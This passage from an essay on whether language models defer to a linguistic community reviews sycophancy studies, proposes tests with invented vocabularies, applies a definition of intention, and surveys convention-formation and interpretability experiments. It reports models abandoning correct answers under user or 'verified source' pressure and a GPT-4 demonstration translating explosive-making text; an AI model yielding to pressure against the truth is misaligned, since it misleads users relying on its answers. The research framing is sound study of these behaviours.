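Both Llama models gave up correct answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when given good evidence, so a tester could learn almost nothing from either model's admission of error.

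A model's insistence on its own use of a word can be equally uninformative. Ma and colleagues also trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On the fact-checking questions, this training made Llama-3.1-8B give way 32.9 percentage points less often, but also made it correct itself from evidence 48.9 to 53.7 points less often. So a model may keep its own usage because its developers trained it not to give in, rather than because it rejects the community's.

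Larger commercial models differ too much for a single "sycophancy" figure to describe their behavior. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven of them in about 760,000 short exchanges. Each exchange contained a question, an answer (usually the model's own), one line from the user and a request to answer again. They also ran a control version without the user's line, so that they could subtract the changes that would have happened anyway.

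On 240 short moral stories, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly questioned its verdict without offering another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was larger after the mild question (21.7 points) than after the opinion (13.1 points). Neither shifted Claude Opus 5's verdicts. Across ten of the models, how much a stated opinion affected a model was almost unrelated to how much a mild question did. The effect of a stated opinion was also about 40 points larger on stories where a model's repeated answers had varied than on stories where they had all agreed.

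Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where changing an answer can be right or wrong. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than correct ones, largely because it redid the calculation. Its share of replies with written working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and when it showed no working it changed its answer 98% of the time. Both models could produce the same sentence admitting a mistake, so a tester who corrects a model's use of a word should record whether the model goes back to the community's texts before it agrees.

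Burge's patient accepts the correction partly because it comes from a doctor, so how models respond to authority also matters. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models the same wrong answers to trivia questions with different endorsements. In one version the prompt attributed the answer to "the verified source", and in another the user claimed to be an expert and to be pretty sure of it. Seven of the models abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers when the wrong one was attributed to the source. For most of them this attribution had a larger effect than the user's claim, though OLMo-2 responded similarly to both. Neither endorsement made Gemini-3.1-Pro give in more often.

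Agreement with false source notes and agreement with mistaken users are partly separate inside the networks. When Kumar and Chopra removed a pattern of activity associated with source notes from Qwen3.5, its agreement with false source notes fell by 69.6 points, while its agreement with mistaken users fell by only 16.8. So a model that resists its users may still agree with false claims labelled "verified". Agreeing with claims because of their label differs from following a community, because the label can appear on a claim that no member of the community would make.

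Following a majority looks more like following a community, since a convention depends on what many people do. But *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that peers who were all wrong made models abandon correct answers far more often than peers who were all right made them abandon wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges offering no alternative answer also made models give up correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones.

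A tester needs to measure whether a machine accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones, an ability Sinha (2026) calls correction selectivity. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha tested seven widely used assistants on 600 multiple-choice questions and concluded that being willing to change an answer does not make a model selective.

The tester also cannot rely on how long a change lasts. Persistence is one of Bratman's marks of intention, but *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that sycophantic behaviour persisted too, at a rate of 78.5%. A model that still uses "arthritis" correctly thirty messages after a correction may only be continuing to agree with the user.

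Most of these experiments involved questions about facts, sums or moral verdicts, not corrections of how someone used a word. In 2024 Millière and Buckner called for sustained experiments on whether language models can meet Putnam's and Kripke's conditions for deferring to human members of a linguistic community. A limited search of preprints found no experiment that tests this directly. The sycophancy studies do show what such an experiment would have to control for.

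### An invented community

Real words such as "arthritis" are poor choices for this test because a model's training data contains thousands of definitions of them. The model may accept the doctor's correction because it had already learned the definition and made a slip. The tester can avoid this by inventing a community and the texts its members have written.

Suppose she writes forty pages of logbooks, letters and minutes by the keepers of an imaginary canal. In the opening pages the keepers call several lock gates "medos", all of which happen to be wooden. She asks the model to complete an inventory of the canal, and it lists an iron gate as a medo. This guess is reasonable but may be wrong, like the patient's belief about his thigh.

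The remaining pages exist in two versions. In the narrow version, the keepers use "medo" only for wooden gates and have another word for iron ones. In the broad version, they call both kinds "medos". The tester copies the conversation, adds one version to each copy, and includes the correction "An iron gate is not a medo" in both. The correction is right according to the narrow version but wrong according to the broad one. The two versions represent Burge's two communities, and the model's history before the pages are added is identical in both copies.

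Using the same sentence for true and false corrections removes a problem that Gupta and colleagues found in *SycEval*. That benchmark compared objections made before a model's answer with those made after it, but at the two mildest strengths only the earlier objections named an alternative answer. In tests on small open models, naming an alternative made the models follow the user 14.1 to 49.5 points more often. When both kinds of objection named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

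The tester also varies where the correction comes from. In half the conversations it appears in a keeper's letter among the pages, and in the other half the user asserts it without giving a reason. In the broad version, the letter's correction can be false if a new apprentice wrote it and the other keepers correct him elsewhere in the pages. The letter should not be labelled "verified" or anything similar, since Kumar and Chopra found that models give in more readily to notes that sound more authoritative. The instructions should also say that the user has never worked on the canal. Otherwise a model that accepts the user's false correction might be deferring to the person it takes to be its teacher, which would satisfy Kripke's condition.

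Some further precautions are routine:

- A control conversation should contain the remaining pages but no correction, because some models will correct the inventory from the pages alone.
- The tester should sample each reply many times. Gupta and colleagues, who drew 20 per question, point out that a model that gives way in 20% of samples will appear never to do so if the software always takes its most probable reply.
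- Instructions about the format of the answer should stay in the same place throughout. When Gupta and colleagues moved one from the objection into the question, Qwen2.5-3B gave way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) suggests that invented vocabularies can be used for this kind of test. Wu and Xiao made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote 761 multiple-choice questions about them. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 69.9% correctly without definitions and 96.6% with them. When it had to write its own explanation of each term from what it already knew, it scored 70.8%, because the explanations corrected 86 wrong answers but spoiled 79 right ones. The useful information therefore came from the definitions rather than the model's memory.

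Even so, invented words are not a complete safeguard. Wu and Xiao's questions each had four options, so random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on only 25.3% of the questions about invented words, and GPT-6 Astra on 12.7%. The wording evidently contained strong clues to the answers, and Wu and Xiao acknowledge that their way of drafting questions could leave such clues. The canal test therefore needs a trial run without the pages to find which items a model can solve from the wording alone. People should also check that the pages support each answer, because when Wu and Xiao had two models check 20 of the invented-word questions, both agreed with the official answer on only 18.

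### Two systems that both accept correction

Suppose two systems take this test and both accept 92% of the true corrections. One, the agreeable system, also accepts 60% of the false corrections, while the other, the selective system, accepts only 8%. A tester who used only true corrections, as Burge's doctor does, could not tell the two apart.

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, gives a way to measure the difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models deciding when to act. If H is the share of true corrections that a system accepts and F is the share of false ones, then

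d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for a rate of 50% and about 1 for 84%. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a system distinguishes true corrections from false ones. The criterion, c, measures the system's bias against accepting corrections, true or false, and a negative value means it accepts them readily.

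| | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable system | 92% | 60% | 1.405 − 0.253 ≈ 1.15 | −0.83 |
| Selective system | 92% | 8% | 1.405 + 1.405 ≈ 2.81 | 0 |

The agreeable system responds differently to true and false corrections, or its d′ would be 0. But it accepts corrections so readily that its agreement is poor evidence that the community uses the word that way. If the tester presents equal numbers of true and false corrections, a correction that the agreeable system accepts is only about 1.5 times as likely to be true as false. For the selective system, the figure is 11.5.

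If the 8% came from only 100 false corrections, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, which would put d′ between about 2.4 and 3.1, still well above the agreeable system's score. The 100 corrections should involve many different invented words, because asking about "medo" 100 times would mostly show how the system handles that one word.

The average acceptance rate for false corrections can also hide differences between their sources. If the agreeable system accepted 90% of false corrections from the user and 30% of those from the apprentice's letter, the average would still be 60%, and the obvious explanation for the difference would be sycophancy. The next table shows what different explanations predict.

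| What drives the replies | Corrections in a letter | Corrections from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user | No special tendency to accept them | Accepts true and false ones |
| Trusting anything that looks like a source | Accepts true and false ones | Accepts fewer |
| Reading the pages well | Accepts true ones only | Accepts true ones only |
| Intending to use words as the keepers do | Accepts true ones only | Accepts true ones only |

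The last two rows are the same. A selective system may treat each correction as a question about what the pages say and answer it correctly without adopting the keepers' vocabulary, as a linguist can study a dialect without speaking it. A d′ of 2.81 would rule out simple agreement with people, but would leave open whether the system is deferring to the keepers' usage or only reading their pages. To find out, the tester would still have to compare the system's unprompted use of "medo" with its predictions of what the keepers would write.

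Philosophers would also disagree about how much a high score matters. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin's suggestion that models defer appropriately just by adapting their use of words to the patterns of human use in their training data. On that view, the selective system defers to the keepers because it adapts its use to theirs, and deferring requires nothing more. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would call this at most weak deference, because it lacks the intention Kripke required. On their view, a d′ of 2.81 would show that the system has an ability needed for deferring, but not that it defers.

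### The aardvark test

Correction tests whether a model gives up its own use of a word for other people's. The tester can also ask the model to depart from other people's use, and check that it applies the new use only where it should. For example, the tester says that in this conversation "Napoleon" is the name of her aardvark, then asks three kinds of question. Some fit only the aardvark (has Napoleon finished his termites?), some fit only the emperor (where did Napoleon die?), and the most useful fit both (did Napoleon like baths?).

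To end the arrangement, the tester could have a second user, who has never heard of the aardvark, join the conversation and ask about the baths. This is more informative than announcing the end, because a model that obeyed the announcement would show only that it follows instructions.

Someone who generally follows common usage but has agreed to one exception would answer the first user about the aardvark and the second about the emperor. A model could fail by never adopting the new meaning, by mixing the two meanings (for example, saying that the aardvark died on Saint Helena), or by using the new meaning with the second user as well.

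Early research gave reason to expect trouble with the first step. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which Min and colleagues put random labels on the worked examples in a prompt, so that a complaint might be labelled "positive". This often made little difference to the models' answers, apparently because the models relied on what the labels ordinarily mean rather than on how the examples used them. Later work, including a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues, also found that what models had already learned about words limited the new uses they would pick up from a prompt.

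Those studies mostly taught the new use through examples. When the prompt states the new use outright, the strongest recent models rarely fail to apply it. Wu and Xiao tested models on 1,244 human-written items from a 2023 collection. Each item gives a word a new meaning and then tests whether the model applies it. GPT-6 Astra did so on 99.8% of the items and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%.

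How often a model adopts a new meaning also depends on how firmly the prompt states it. In translation experiments, *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) found that models used a supplied meaning 75.07% of the time when it was introduced with "means", but 57.34% of the time when it was introduced with "may mean". The rate fell in every model, by 9.33 to 32.70 percentage points. A cooperative listener would do the same, since a tentative definition gives less reason to depart from normal usage. The tester should therefore use the same firm wording whenever she redefines a word.

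Keeping the two meanings apart is harder. Goworek and Dubossarsky told Qwen2.5-14B to treat one word as if it were another, and tested 870 ordered pairs of common words. In one example, "letter" takes on the meaning of "mouse", and the model has to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, the redefinition raised the probability of the word with the new meaning ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and reduced the probability of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

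Goworek and Dubossarsky then inserted one sentence between the redefinition and the test. After an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs, the model went back to preferring "mouse". The same sentence had almost no effect without the redefinition. A sentence that used "letter" in the new way changed the model's preference little.

The model may have had no settled policy about the word, since one stray sentence was enough to undo the new usage. Or it may have taken the sentence about the mouse as a sign that the speaker had dropped that usage, as a person might. The aardvark test can separate these readings by changing who writes the sentence. A stranger's remark that Napoleon lost at Waterloo is no reason to think that the owner has renamed her pet. If the model then stops using the name for the aardvark, it is responding to the latest use of the word, whoever wrote it. Goworek and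 Dubossarsky studied a single, fairly small model, so it remains to be seen whether newer ones do this.

There is less evidence about whether models return to the ordinary meaning once a redefinition is withdrawn. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinitions from their prompts, both GPT models used the ordinary meaning on about 98% of the items. But these were separate prompts, so the models had no redefinition to abandon. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* comes closer to testing this, with discouraging results. Models often kept using a supplied definition even when the prompt told them to ignore it.

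A model that returns to a word's usual meaning may simply have lost track of the new definition. Wu and Xiao's other results show how strongly models favour familiar meanings when they aren't given a definition. Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 44.2% of the questions about redefined common words wrongly, compared with 14.8% for words with their usual meaning. For GPT-6 Astra the figures were 36.5% and 4.2%. DeepSeek V4 Flash also gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts at 93 of 229 questions it had got wrong. A model can therefore use the common meaning consistently without having decided to follow the community.

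In a long conversation, the line that introduced the aardvark may have little influence by the time the stranger arrives, and the model would then talk about the emperor by default. To check for this, the tester should have the aardvark's owner return and ask what Napoleon had for breakfast. If the model's answer to the stranger was about the emperor and its answer to the owner is about the termites, it has retained the exception and kept track of whom it was for.

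## Testing what a choice of words is aimed at

A model that uses "Napoleon" for the aardvark when talking to the animal's owner, and for the emperor when talking to a stranger, is adapting its words to its listener. It may be trying to be understood or to follow each person's usage, or it may only be continuing each conversation in the most likely way. One way to find out what someone is aiming for is to give them what they seem to want and see whether they continue what they were doing.

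### If the outcome came anyway

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues build a definition on this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If something else were about to destroy the car, he would still want the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

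We can ask the same question about a word. Suppose a British woman is telling a Canadian where she has put the luggage. In this invented example, the Canadian understands "trunk" with probability 0.95 and "boot" with probability 0.10. The woman gains 1 if she is understood and loses 0.1 if she gives up her usual British word. The table compares the two words with and without a translator who makes sure the Canadian understands either one.

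| Word | No translator | Perfect translator |
|---|---|---|
| "Trunk" | 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| "Boot" | 0.10 | 1.0 |

Adding the translator changes the better word for her to use from "trunk" to "boot". If she switches, this is evidence that she said "trunk" to be understood. If she had only been picking up the Canadian's way of talking, the translator would have given her no reason to stop.

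Ward and colleagues express the condition as an inequality. Let π be the policy that the agent follows (here, saying "trunk"), π̂ an alternative policy ("boot"), and U the agent's total utility. Y is a set of outcomes, and W is the set of circumstances in which the guarantee applies. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in W as π would have made it].

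Here Y is whether the Canadian understands. If the guarantee applies in all circumstances, the Canadian is as likely to understand "boot" as "trunk". That probability is 0.95, slightly less than the perfect translator's 1. Since 0.85 is less than 0.95, the inequality holds.

The definition also requires that no smaller choice of Y or W would do. Otherwise Bob's list of guaranteed outcomes could include Alice's car as well as the money, and destroying the car would count as intended. Y can still contain several outcomes if the agent needed all of them. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and save tax, and she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits.

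The test also works with an imperfect translator. If the translator corrects a fraction r of the misunderstandings, "trunk" is worth 0.85 + 0.05r and "boot" is worth 0.10 + 0.90r, so "boot" is better only when r is above about 0.88. A speaker with these values should keep saying "trunk" if the translator corrects half the misunderstandings, and switch to "boot" if it corrects 95% of them. A tester can use this to check for a cruder habit, such as going back to British English whenever a translator is present.

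### What GPT-4 did when it got what it seemed to want

A tester does not know a model's utilities, or whether it has any. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural definition. Γ stands for the way a system's policy depends on its situation M, and the system behaviourally intends Y if fixing Y changes the policy:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed in W as π would have made it).

Y and W must again be no larger than necessary. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system chooses the best policy under every possible change to its situation, and follows π rather than π̂ only when π is strictly better. The second requirement matters for word choice because a speaker who likes "boot" and "trunk" equally has no reason to switch to "boot" when the translator arrives, even though she said "trunk" in order to be understood. Switching is therefore stronger evidence that a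 speaker has an aim than not switching is that she lacks it.

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural definition on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 urged the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4's first answer was meant to make the user seek medical help.

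In another demonstration they instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana". This looks like a choice of means to an end, but the end came from the instructions. These are also single exchanges, so they do not show how often GPT-4 would behave this way.

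In one demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this odd result implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

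Mentioning a translator could also have effects besides guaranteeing understanding, such as making the conversation more formal. The tester can control for this by ensuring understanding in several unrelated ways. In one version the Canadian has lived in Leeds for years, and in another he has a photograph of the car with the right compartment circled. She should also include a version in which the translator is there only for a third guest. If the model returns to "boot" in the first two versions but not in the last, the mere mention of a translator is a poor explanation for the change.

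Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet the assumptions behind the definition. They also distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from an intention for the future. A model could pass the translator test in one reply without any of the persistence that Bratman expects of a plan.

### A hearer who calls elms "beeches"

Ward and colleagues also apply their test to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so a program trained on it reaches both together and appears to be trying to get the coin. But when other researchers put the coin directly in front of this program, it still went to the end of the level.

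Being understood and using words as the community does nearly always go together, so the tester needs a case that separates them. Suppose a speaker knows that Nils, and nobody else, calls elms "beeches". She has to tell him which of two trees to prune, and it is the elm. If she aims only to be understood, she should say "beech". If she also aims to use words as other people do, she should say "elm" and explain that she means the tree he calls a beech. Davidson held that communication requires only the aim of being understood.

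Changes in the situation also affect the two aims differently. Suppose the speaker gains 1 from being understood and 0.2 from conforming, and loses 0.05 by giving an explanation. Nils finds the right tree with probability 0.95 if she says "beech" or explains what she means by "elm", and with probability 0.10 if she says only "elm". In the second column, a ribbon marks the right tree, so Nils will find it whatever she calls it. In the third, there is no ribbon, but everyone else has started calling these trees "beeches" too.

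| Reply | Nils alone says "beech" | A ribbon marks the tree | Everyone says "beech" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beech" | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| "Elm" | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| "Elm", with an explanation | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.90 |

A speaker with both aims gives the explanation in the first case, drops it when there is a ribbon, and drops "elm" when the community's usage changes. So she gave the explanation to help Nils understand, and used the word "elm" to conform. If she didn't care about conforming, she would say "beech" in the first and third cases and have no reason to prefer either word in the second.

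To guarantee conformity, the tester has to change what the community does. Having an editor replace "beech" with "elm" afterwards would not be enough, because the speaker would still have used the word in Nils's way. With a language model, the tester should also use invented words and an invented community, as in the canal test. She has to make clear that Nils's usage is his alone, because if his whole village shared it, a speaker who said "beech" might be conforming to the village.

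A model that only repeats the hearer's latest use of a word would say "beech" in all three cases. One that had learned a fixed habit of correcting users would say "elm" and explain in all three. Neither would vary its reply from case to case, as a speaker with both aims does. A model that had learned from text how such speakers talk might vary its reply in the same way, but it would have to apply what it had learned to a community it had never read about, and respond separately to the ribbon and to the change in usage.

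### Partners who settle on a name

Most experiments on how models adapt to partners use a repeated reference game. A speaker describes one of several pictures so that a listener can pick it out, and the same pictures come up repeatedly. The pictures are often tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric shapes, because these figures have no standard names. Two people may start with "the one that looks like an orange dinosaur" and end with "the dinosaur". Psychologists call such an agreement between partners a conceptual pact.

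In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested five models of the time in games with four similar images and six rounds. When given only the rules, none of the models shortened its descriptions as people do. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer ones in later rounds, and the other two mostly repeated themselves. Telling the models to give no more information than necessary made GPT-4 and Claude write less, but they kept introducing new words. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude shortened their descriptions and settled on a wording only when told to do both.

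The models did better as listeners. When the images appeared only once, at the start, GPT-4 and Claude ended with 100% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for people. But each image kept the same label throughout, so the models could have succeeded by matching a new description to an earlier one without looking at the images.

The models may still have aimed to be understood. Hua and Artzi point out that models perceive no effort in communicating. A speaker who saves no effort by being brief has no reason to shorten a description that works, however much she wants the listener to understand. The results are evidence that the models did not aim to save effort. When a model shortens its descriptions because it was told to, this shows at most that it follows instructions.

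In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a model based on Gemma-3-12B produce four descriptions at each turn of a simulated game, and trained it to prefer the shortest one that led a listener model to the right picture. When the trained model played with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by 16%. For tangrams, the figures were 29% and 27%. Training for success alone made descriptions 7% longer over a game, and training for brevity alone made the model harder to understand.

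The trained model behaves as though it valued both being understood and using few words, like the woman with the luggage. But training selected for this behaviour directly, and a habit of shortening descriptions that have already worked could also produce it. To test whether the model is aiming to be understood or following a habit, a tester could let the listener see which picture is the target and make sure the speaker knows this. A speaker who describes pictures in order to be understood would then have no reason to describe the target carefully, while a trained habit might continue.

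Training models to copy people can have a similar effect. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that training on ordinary human conversations made models much better at forming conventions in a reference game they had not trained on. The training may have given them a new aim, but we would also expect this improvement if they had only learned how people's wording changes when they mention something again.

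More recent models do adapt in some of these games. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs take turns describing ten tangrams over 50 rounds. Each pair was two people, two copies of GPT-5, or a person and GPT-5.

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block of ten rounds | Words per description, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
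| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | In between, about 30 at the end |

The GPT-5 pairs clearly used their history, since they failed almost half the time at first. They may have agreed on descriptions to succeed. But a listener could also reach 99% accuracy by finding the earlier description most like the new one and choosing the figure that the feedback had linked to it. This method requires memory and a partner that repeats itself, so it suits two copies of the same model well.

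A speaker who wants to be understood should keep a description that worked and change one that failed. Jones and colleagues looked for this pattern in an exploratory analysis. People reused more of a description after a success, and so did GPT-5 when its partner was another copy of GPT-5. When GPT-5 was describing figures to a person, the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons such as "leaping dancer", to keep its descriptions very short and to shorten them further during the game. Its reuse of wording then did depend on success, though pairs of GPT-5 and a person were still less accurate than pairs of people. Instructions about style therefore seem to have affected whether GPT-5 responded to failure, which is some evidence against the idea that a steady aim of being understood had guided its wording.

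Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) got worse results from a similar game in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. They studied 89 pairs over four rounds each, with people and models in either role, and concluded that models could not produce and interpret descriptions well enough for smooth communication. Jones and colleagues note that accuracy between two models fell from round to round in this study. One partner gave all the descriptions, whereas partners took turns in the game Jones and colleagues used. Because similar games gave such different results, neither study supports a general claim about whether models adapt.

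### Agreement without a shared history

Two models can use the same words for a figure without either having followed the other, just as two botanists who have never met will both call an elm an elm. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, controlled for this by comparing real pairs with pseudo-pairs. They made each pseudo-pair by combining one speaker from each of two different games, using rounds in which the speakers were describing the same figure at about the same stage. Both speakers had experience of describing the figure, but not with each other.

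For people, the odds that a turn contained wording shared by the pair were 6.85 times as high in real pairs as in pseudo-pairs, whose members had never interacted. For GPT-5, shared wording appeared in about 98% of cases in both kinds of pair, so it was not evidence that the partners were adapting to each other.

The result is weaker evidence that GPT-5 cannot adapt to a partner. Its turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with about 7 for people, and a turn counted as shared if it contained at least one shared expression. Nearly all of GPT-5's long turns qualified, so a shared history could hardly raise the proportion of shared turns. The GPT-5 games also ended as soon as a speaker gave away the target's label, so a pair mentioned each figure only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 times for people.

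*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) also suggests that models make limited use of a shared history. In an experiment it describes, models overheard people's games but, unlike people, did not reliably benefit from starting to listen earlier.

Wang and colleagues' control would also be useful in the tests with "medo" and "elm". Before concluding that a model follows a partner's usage, the tester should check how often the model chooses the same word after talking with someone else.

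### Populations that settle on a letter

A pair can agree on a name without belonging to any wider community. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied groups, using 24 copies of a model. They repeatedly picked two copies at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy could see only its own last five rounds.

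With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups using Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. Players who never changed their letter could then overturn the convention if they made up a large enough share of the group, which ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter.

In a version with two letters, a Llama 3.1 player that had matched its first partner kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. A player who wanted to match would behave this way. But the prompt stated that each player's objective was to collect points, described how to earn them, and asked the model which letter the player should pick, so a model could continue the text sensibly without having adopted that objective.

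Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, give another explanation. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move, so the players may have been reproducing training data about such games. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that a group would never agree if every member stuck to its first successful letter, because different pairs start with different letters. They add that a minority could not have overturned the convention if the players had been following a memorised script.

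This is a good reply to the claim that the models were acting out a known ending. It does not show that they had aims, because simpler systems also reach agreement. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that a standard theoretical model reproduced the course of agreement in their results well, though its players follow a few fixed rules and nobody would say they intend anything.

The experiment gives even less support to the idea that the models intended to conform to a community. The prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a group. When Flint Ashery and colleagues later asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, every answer was one player. A convention spread through the group, apparently without any member believing there was a group to conform to. So a shared convention among models is not evidence that any of them intends to follow it.

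The game could be changed to test for that intention. Suppose the tester tells a player that 22 of the others use Q but its current partner uses M, and awards the same points whichever letter it chooses. A player that follows its partner should choose M, and one that follows the group should choose Q. The tester should then repeat the game with the letters swapped, because the models favour some letters over others. Llama 3.1 players chose M 51% of the time in their first round and 56% by their third. A player that follows the group should change its letter when the group does, while one that favours M should choose M both times.

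## Examining internal states and self-reports

In the letter game, a tester sees only which letter a player chooses. If the player is a language model, she can also record the numbers inside the network before it chooses, change some of them, and rerun the conversation.

When Sita says "bat" and means the animal, something in her favours the animal before she says the word. A state that did this in a model would have to exist before the model wrote "bat" and differ depending on which kind of bat the word stood for. Altering the state should change the word or, since both kinds of bat have the same name, at least what the model goes on to say with it. The state should also keep influencing the text, so that if a user later asks which bat the model meant, the answer depends on the state.

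### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model produces one token at a time, it might write most of the second line before choosing a rhyme, and the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, expected this.

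A single unit in a network often responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the first, using 30 million "features" that tend to respond to something narrower, such as one word or one rhyming sound. They traced which features had contributed to the final "rabbit". Because the imitation is imperfect, these traces only suggest how the original model works. To check them, the researchers suppressed or strengthened the activity in the original model that corresponded to particular features, and looked at what it wrote.

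Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". A similar change at any other position had no effect on the last word. The features also influenced the words leading up to the last one. They promoted "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them changed that part of the line.

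The researchers then inserted the features for "rabbit" and "green" at the planning stage in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, inserting the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is good evidence of a state that comes before a word and helps cause it. It is less clear that the state at the line break settles anything, as Bratman says an intention does. Two candidate words were active there, so the choice between them may still have been open.

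The evidence about meaning is weaker. The "green" feature responds to that word in many contexts, and even to misspellings of it, so it may have more to do with the word than with the colour. But Lindsey and colleagues count a line ending in "a timid hare" as a success for "rabbit", which would be odd if the inserted state only pushed the model towards a certain spelling. It also raises a question about how strictly they counted successes. A tester could learn more from an ambiguous rhyme word. If the first line ended in "cat" and the model planned to end the second with "bat", she could check whether the state at the line break already distinguished the animal from the sports equipment.

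Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed planning in the others, or the model may not always plan. They say their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish. They add that even these cases capture only a small part of what happens in the model. So the study shows that this model sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how often models plan their words in ordinary prose.

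### States a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a planned rhyme in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a different technique called the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. Let h(ℓ, t) be the vector at layer ℓ and token position t, and let h(final, t′) be the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. A small change in the first vector leads to a change in the second. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these rates of change over many positions and 1,000 passages of text:

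J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Multiplying a state by J(ℓ), then converting the result to token scores as the model normally does with last-layer vectors, gives a ranking of words. Averaging over many passages picks out words that the state makes the model ready to say in general, rather than words it happens to lead to in one passage.

Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of this second line. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the state that corresponded to "fight" with one that corresponded to "light", and left the rest unchanged. The line now ended in "morning light", so the swap had also changed the word before the rhyme.

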